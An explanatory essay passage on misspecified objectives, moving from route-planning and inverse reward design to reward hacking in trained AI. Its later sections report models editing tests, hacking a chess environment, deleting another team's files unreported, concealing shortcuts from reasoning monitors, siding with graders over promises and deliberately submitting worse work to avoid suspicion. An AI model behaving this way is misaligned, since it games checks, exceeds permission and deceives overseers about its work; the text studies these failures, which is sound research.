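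The researchers report that they applied the learned costs at large scale in Google Maps. Because the method learns a cost for each segment, Google can calculate and store the costs in advance, then answer each request with an ordinary fast search. Later research has tried to make such models easier to interpret. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues that imitated an opaque model of choice with a simple one whose preferences people could read.

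### The written objective as evidence

A formula that a designer has already written is also evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed using it this way in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The machine asks which true objectives would have led a sensible designer to write this formula for the situations the designer had in mind:

P(true objective | written formula) ∝ P(written formula | true objective) × P(true objective)

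Suppose a designer tests a route planner in a city where every road is paved, and writes an objective with no penalty for unpaved roads. The missing penalty is no evidence of whether the designer minds unpaved roads, because including one wouldn't change any route in the city.

Now the planner has to find a route in rural Nevada, where the highway takes 60 minutes and a dirt track takes 50. Suppose it assigns equal probability to dirt carrying no penalty and to each minute on dirt being as bad as ten extra minutes. The track then counts as either 50 or 550 minutes, an average of 300, so the planner takes the highway. If the designer had tested the formula on dirt roads and still left out the penalty, the planner would have had good reason to take the track. The method requires the map to record which roads are unpaved and the planner to allow for the possibility that this matters.

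Mechergui and Sreedharan argue in *Expectation Alignment* that looking for a single true reward function can fail when the user is wrong about the machine. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user has mixed them up. Any reward that makes the robot press the correct switch will look wrong to the user. This problem depends on rewarding switch presses. If the user could reward reaching the safe state instead, the same reward would work whichever switch led there. Still, the example shows why a machine might ask what the user expected to happen instead of taking the reward function literally.

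Expectation alignment works out which plans the user would have thought best under the written reward. If all those plans visit a state, the user may want the robot to reach it, and if none of them do, the user may want the robot to avoid it. The robot looks for a plan that satisfies all these possible wishes. If it can't find one, it asks the user about the states that cause the conflict, with questions such as "do I need to avoid s?"

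### A question that separates two readings

*Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps. The user expects it to use a watering can and doesn't know it can use a hose. The robot sprays the plants with the hose, the water shatters the hot lamps, and sparks set the greenhouse on fire.

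The request could mean "water the plants" or "water the plants and keep the lamps dry". Say the robot has three plans:

| Plan | Minutes | Lamps stay dry? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the hose | 2 | No |
| Cover the lamps, then use the hose | 4 | Yes |
| Use the watering can | 10 | Yes |

The robot can find out which reading is right by asking "Do the lamps need to stay dry?" If the answer is no, it can use the hose straight away, and if it's yes, it should cover the lamps first. Asking "Did you expect me to use the watering can?" doesn't help, because the user would say yes on either reading. The robot can find the useful question by comparing the end of the plan the user expected, when the lamps are dry, with the end of its own quickest plan, when they are wet.

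Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, point out that people leave out requirements they believe the robot will meet anyway. A general question such as "Is that all you need?" would probably miss these requirements. They suggest asking the user for a plan and working out where it would lead if the user's beliefs about the robot were true. In their example, someone who wants tea tells the robot to climb a ladder and fetch the good tea leaves from a cupboard. The robot can't climb, but if it could, the plan would end with tea made from good leaves and a ladder by the cupboard. The user's full goal must be some part of that final state, so the robot can ask about the leaves and the ladder instead of everything in the kitchen.

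In tests on small grid worlds, Mechergui and Sreedharan's method needed an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the type and size of the problem, and the resulting plans never violated the user's expectations. A version of inverse reward design usually violated at least one, but the researchers had replaced its central calculation with a simpler one, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original. They also tested their own method under ideal conditions, giving it the simulated user's exact beliefs about the robot and having the user answer every question correctly.

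Sikes and colleagues propose changing the greenhouse instead, by removing the hose or covering the lamps. This protects the lamps even if nobody thinks to ask about them on the day, but someone has to foresee what kind of mismatch might occur.

### Wishes, mistakes and missing options

All methods that learn from behaviour need some assumption about how people make mistakes. Suppose a driver can take only the direct route or the main roads, and takes the main roads 73% of the time. Let β be how closely the driver's choices follow their preferences, so that

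P(main roads) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(8w − 8)))

Three very different drivers would behave this way:

| w | β | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1.125 | 1 | Slightly prefers the main roads and chooses carefully |
| 2 | 0.125 | Strongly prefers the main roads but often chooses carelessly |
| 0 | −0.125 | Doesn't mind side streets and tends to pick the worse route |

Trips with other travel times would help tell the drivers apart, because the careful driver reacts much more to a difference of one minute. They would also show that the third driver tends to choose slower routes. But that driver could hate long drives and choose badly, or like them and choose well. An observer can rule out either explanation only by assuming something about what people want or how they choose.

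Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that any behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and ways of choosing. For example, a person might want the exact opposite of what their choices suggest and always fail to get it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right combination, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible ones.

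The result rules out learning preferences from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with reasonable assumptions, such as that most drivers dislike wasting time. People rely on assumptions like this whenever they guess what someone else wants. But a wrong assumption can produce a confident and wrong estimate, and more data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.

False beliefs have a similar effect. A driver may avoid a street because they wrongly think it is closed. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, methods that don't model how actions lead to outcomes implicitly assume rational expectations, meaning that people predict those outcomes correctly. Such a method could mistake the driver's belief for a dislike of the street.

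People can also choose only from the options they know about. The Google trips came from people who were following the app's directions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on learning route choices, cautions that routes selected by a platform do not necessarily show what the population prefers. If the app never suggests a scenic road, few people will drive it, and a planner trained on their trips may infer that they dislike it. Showing some drivers a wider choice of routes would provide better evidence than collecting more trips made under the old advice.

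### Machines that stay uncertain

Another response is to have the machine consider several possible objectives instead of settling on one. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues formalised this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine act together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine therefore has a reason to watch what the person does and to ask questions.

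For example, a route planner might assign equal probability to a driver's w being 0.5 or 3. If it has to choose without asking, the main roads are best, with a cost of 28 in either case. If it asks and learns that w is 0.5, it can choose the direct route, at a cost of 24. Asking reduces the average cost from 28 to 26, so it is worthwhile if the interruption bothers the driver less than two extra minutes of driving would. If the planner already assigns a 95% probability to w being 3, asking saves only 0.2 minutes on average, and it should probably choose the main roads without asking.

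This makes the number of questions depend on how much the answers matter, whereas some language models habitually ask too few or too many before they write a model for the solver. The same reasoning gives the machine a reason to accept correction, because a person who tries to stop it probably has information about the objective that it lacks.

But the machine's uncertainty covers only the objectives included as candidates. If every candidate is a weight on side streets, no answer will lead it to the mixed route, which is right for a driver with a five-minute limit. More answers may even increase its confidence in a wrong objective, because one wrong candidate will usually fit them better than the others. Mechergui and Sreedharan similarly note that the machine's estimate of the person's reward may be incorrect or incomplete. A system can guard against this by checking how well its best candidate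 explains the person's choices and requesting help if the fit is poor.

An assistance game must also include the right people. In the example with 1,000 drivers and two roads, the drivers fill the side streets whether each car's harm to residents is equivalent to 6 minutes of driving or 60, so no inverse method could infer the size of that harm from their choices. If the app's game includes only the driver, the app has an incentive to learn the driver's preferences about side streets but not the residents'.

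## Specification failure in trained AI systems

Unlike a route planner, most current AI systems use their objective, the reward function, only during training.

### What carries over from solvers

Training is also a search. The procedure tries out many behaviours, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If something the designer wants doesn't affect the score, it can't affect which behaviour the score favours, just as an unstated wish can't affect a solver's answer.

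Suppose a coding model makes 1,000 attempts at some tasks, and a program gives a point to each attempt that passes a set of tests. The model tries to write working code in 990 attempts, and in the other 10 it edits the tests so that anything passes. The developer then trains the model to imitate the attempts that earned a point.

| Difficulty | Honest passes | Passes from edited tests | Edited share of all passes |
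|---|---|---|---|
| Half of honest attempts succeed | 495 | 10 | 2% |
| One honest attempt in 99 succeeds | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| No honest attempt succeeds | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The model initially edited the tests in 1% of attempts, regardless of task difficulty. If it closely imitates the successful attempts, it will edit the tests about 2% of the time on the easy tasks and half the time on the hard ones. Even if the developer objects to edited tests, that objection does not affect these rates. Tasks beyond the model's ability are the most dangerous to train on, because cheating is the only behaviour that is rewarded on those tasks.

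Correcting a solver's formula corrects its next answer, whereas a trained model keeps its habits after the developer fixes the reward function, until someone trains it again. Those habits also depend on what the model learned before reward training. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it can have habits, including good ones, that the reward function doesn't cover. If the coding model had never edited a test, training would have had no edits to reinforce, even though the reward function would have scored them highly. An exact solver has no such habits, so it will cross the wet floor whenever its formula ranks that route best.

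A trained model may also not pursue the score at all, like the agent that learned to follow its partner instead of visiting the spheres in order. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. A solver with the same objective and a map of a new level would have gone to the coin wherever it was. The paper also mentions a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of recognising signs of the disease.

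### Specification gaming, from a boat race to coding agents

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the written objective in a way its designer did not want. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained on the video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish a boat race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. An exact solver would probably have done something similar, because circling earned more points than racing.

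Language models are a more complicated case because people can give them goals in words. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the results from the August 2025 version of the study. OpenAI's o3 won no games by ordinary play, but it hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs. The earlier o1-preview attempted to do so in 36% of 123 runs.

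Ward holds that nothing malfunctioned and the models pursued the objective they were given. That describes the boat well but is less convincing for o3. "Win" was an instruction, not the reward function used to train the model, and o3 had surely learned the rules of chess from its training text. A person given the same instruction would know that changing the position on the board doesn't count as winning. The task was also designed to be hopeless, so these rates don't show how often the models would cheat in a game they could win.

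Cheating on programming tests matters more in practice, since people use these models to write software. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems from an existing collection in an environment where cheating was easy. An agent could write the expected test answers into its program or edit the test files. The researchers tried to catch cheating with extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model that judged the work, and software that detected edits to the test files. They then compared all three methods with human reviews.

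The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little. This is surprising because hidden tests are the usual remedy for memorised answers. A likely reason is that a genuine attempt with a bug also fails hidden tests, so a failure doesn't distinguish cheating from an ordinary bug. Someone who reads the program can often tell the two apart immediately.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measures how often 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek take shortcuts in multi-step tasks. The tasks include natural opportunities to do so, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from data stored near the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 took them 13.9% of the time. Of two closely related DeepSeek models tested on identical tasks, the one with more reinforcement learning took shortcuts substantially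 more often. That comparison is better evidence about the effect of training than a ranking of different companies' models, which differ in many other ways.

Newer models vary even more. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, published by the safety firm Gray Swan in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Such a wide spread means that gaming can't be a fixed consequence of training on a score, and some developers have evidently found ways to reduce it, at least in tests.

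One of Gray Swan's examples shows the kind of side effect a solver might cause. An agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams shared. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

### A penalty on mentioning shortcuts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In October 2026 Google described how training can spoil this evidence. In one training run, a penalty intended for shortcuts had accidentally fallen on the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The passage gives three measurements:

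| Measurement | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks it didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Judging by the model's solutions, shortcuts became more common during training, although measuring only what the model said would have made the training look like a great success. At the start, mentions of shortcuts were a reasonable proxy for their use, because the model openly discussed nearly 89% of the shortcuts it took. But training penalized the discussion, and a model can avoid such a penalty by taking shortcuts without discussing them, which is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

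Combining the figures gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect, because a suspicious feature in a solution isn't a confirmed shortcut. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If shortcuts rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end and didn't mention about 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80. Its use of hacking-related words fell much faster, so the model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

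Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. It is much weaker evidence that the pressure caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway because shortcuts earned a reward.

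Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy must be tempting to break, since it leaves some visible bad reasoning unpunished, but a developer who punishes that reasoning can no longer check whether the punishment worked. Even without a penalty, the reasoning may be an imperfect record. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

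### Models that side with the grader

The coin agent learned to pursue something that coincided with its reward, but a language model can also learn to pursue the reward itself. During training, an automated grader scores the model's answers, and a capable model may learn to infer what the grader checks. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

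Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model may hack its reward by skipping difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about a grader, while a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. Its outputs then look the same as those of a model that follows its developers' intent, so Højmark and colleagues needed a way to distinguish the two.

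They did it by changing what the model treated as true about the grader. Putting a claim about the grader in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. Instead, the researchers trained the model further on invented textbooks, academic papers and news articles, all written as though the claim were a fact. One copy of the model read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy read the reverse. If f is the use of list comprehensions, then

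grader gap = rate of f when the grader favours f and the leadership opposes it − rate of f when the grader opposes f and the leadership favours it

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. A model that just used more list comprehensions after reading about them would have a gap near zero, because both copies read about them.

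The researchers ran this experiment on checkpoints of o3, copies of the model saved at different stages of a training run that trained its capabilities and included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the average gap in the grader's favour tended to rise from the early checkpoints to the late ones across 14 coding evaluations, though by more in some than in others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional European law. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, and not to every authority it read about.

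Coding style is harmless, so another test used honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then couldn't complete its task without the tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise, each from about 300 samples:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
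| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents describe OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewards. The late checkpoint was able to keep its promise, and did so 91% of the time when honesty was to its advantage. Before it read any documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. The researchers found the same pattern in a second evaluation, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports for a regulator.

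Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to hack its rewards. That version had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers also made three versions that each flattered either the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gap was largest for the authority it flattered. These checks make it unlikely that the o3 result was an accident of the wording.

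The result is limited to unfinished checkpoints that OpenAI never released in that form, reading deliberately false documents about a stark conflict. Safety training might have turned the late checkpoint into a model that sides with its developers, or it might have taught the model that graders reward siding with developers. A good score on a safety test couldn't show which had happened. The same ambiguity limits what low rates of cheating in published benchmarks can establish. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. One o3 run is weak evidence for that forecast, although Anthropic has found related signs. Its monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, though a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

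The experiment also can't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to keep some other goal from being changed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on reward alone misses similar motivations that are about as plausible and carry different risks. Models with any of these motivations could get the same scores in training and behave differently only later, for example when no grader is present.

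### Understanding what people mean

Unlike a solver, which has only the written objective, a language model has a great deal of information about what a designer meant but didn't write. Nobody would need to tell a current model that a person can't eat 200 bouillon cubes a day, or that a robot carrying a box should avoid the vase. If misspecification happens mainly because people leave out what seems obvious, a system that has this information should prevent most such errors.

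OpenAI has built its guidance around models' ability to understand what people intend. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document written in ordinary language, as its formal framework for model behaviour. The version of 29 October 2026 has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation.

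Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". A new part of the Model Spec explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what someone wants. Developers and users can direct the model only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. These boundaries act as constraints, and faithfulness to intent is the closest thing the Spec has to an objective.

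In the Spec, care includes attention to the circumstances of people an action affects and respect for relevant social norms. An assistant that followed the Spec while planning a route would have some reason to consider the residents of a side street, even if the driver never mentioned them. The Spec is also partly in line with Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's suggestion that AI systems should fill the gaps in their objectives with outside norms.

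It is less clear how much the document helps when wishes conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer. Such examples teach a model little about difficult cases. He nevertheless considers the previous version solid and the new one similar to it. The criticism seems important because reading a request more intelligently doesn't resolve a conflict between a driver's convenience and a street's quiet.

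The more serious objection is that a model can understand a wish without acting on it. The user who asked for an odd number stated the wish outright, and the model still answered 4. In the promise experiment, the late checkpoint's written reasoning often made the choice explicit, so the model had noticed the promise. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To do that, a model needs a good understanding of what people would object to. The skill that helps it infer a user's unstated wishes also helps it infer what a grader will reward and what a reviewer will miss.

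The Model Spec is written in words, but training still optimizes a score. To train a model to follow the Spec, a developer has to choose examples, write instructions for graders and decide how to combine the graders' judgements. Meaning can be lost at each of these steps, as it was when programmers translated the speed limit into code. A grader that checks whether an answer looks faithful to the user's intent will reward an answer that looks faithful even if it isn't.

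A model that has learned to look beyond the literal request for the user's intent may also infer permission the user never gave, whereas a solver never exceeds the constraints in its formula. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission for actions that nobody wanted.

OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect its new Spec, and the company is exploring training methods that would help them absorb the principles, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). In a similar project listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained models to understand the content of their specification before the usual alignment training, and this improved how the models generalised from that training.

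Language models have probably closed much of the gap for wishes that almost everyone shares and that training doesn't reward them for ignoring. They have done less for wishes that people haven't settled, such as how much quiet is worth. Better understanding of what people want doesn't by itself prevent cheating that training has rewarded. A current coding model that edits tests, for example, very likely understands that programmers want working programs.

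### Sorting the failures

A wrong objective and a wrongly learned goal can produce the same behavior, but they need different fixes. The developer fixes a wrong objective by changing what earns a reward, and a wrongly learned goal by adding training examples in which that goal and the intended one earn different rewards.

| Case | Diagnosis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Wrong objective | Circling in the lagoon earned more points than racing |
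| Gemini training run | Wrong objective | The penalty applied to reasoning about shortcuts |
| Coin | Wrong learned goal | The reward was for the coin, but running right always reached it |
| Late o3 checkpoint | Probably a wrong learned goal | Following the grader and following the developers often earned the same reward |
| Chess against Stockfish | Unclear | The instruction omitted a rule that o3 had surely learned |
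| Shared build cache | Unclear | The agent may not have known who was using the files |

The verdict on the o3 checkpoint is only "probably" because its graders may also have rewarded behaviour its developers didn't want. If some training tasks gave full marks to solutions that used forbidden methods, the reward function was wrong on those tasks, and the model's preference for satisfying the grader could have grown from them. OpenAI could check how the grader scored the training episodes in which the model broke a rule. Adding more examples would do little to fix the problem if a faulty grader scored those too. Højmark and colleagues warn that even with an accurate grader, a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets the same reward as one that shares the developers' aims, so training cannot penalise it.

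For the chess game, Palisade could easily start by telling the same model to win by legal moves only, and to resign if it can't. If the tampering nearly stopped, the failure would lie mostly in the original request, which left those conditions out. If the tampering continued, the model must have learned to put the result above the instruction. Training records would then be needed to tell whether this came from a wrong objective or a wrong learned goal. If earlier tasks had rewarded similar tampering, the objective was at fault.

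The build cache case needs different evidence, and researchers could start by checking the log for any sign the agent saw that another team was using the files. If the agent saw none, it lacked information, and the failure is closer to the missing water content in Dantzig's food tables than to a wrong objective or a wrong goal. If it saw a sign and deleted the files anyway, the researchers could run it again with and without a grader that checks for harm to other teams. A large difference in the agent's behavior between the two conditions would point to reward-seeking.

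Developers sometimes can't identify the cause of a failure even with full access to their own models. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that it could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common across its successive production models, and it suspects, with some evidence, that changes to its training environments are responsible. Successive production models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. A sharper test would train two copies of the same starting model, one in the old environments and one in the new, and compare them on the same tasks.

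Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope. As with the unwinnable chess game, a model cannot succeed legitimately, so one that reports a solution must have broken the rules or made it up.
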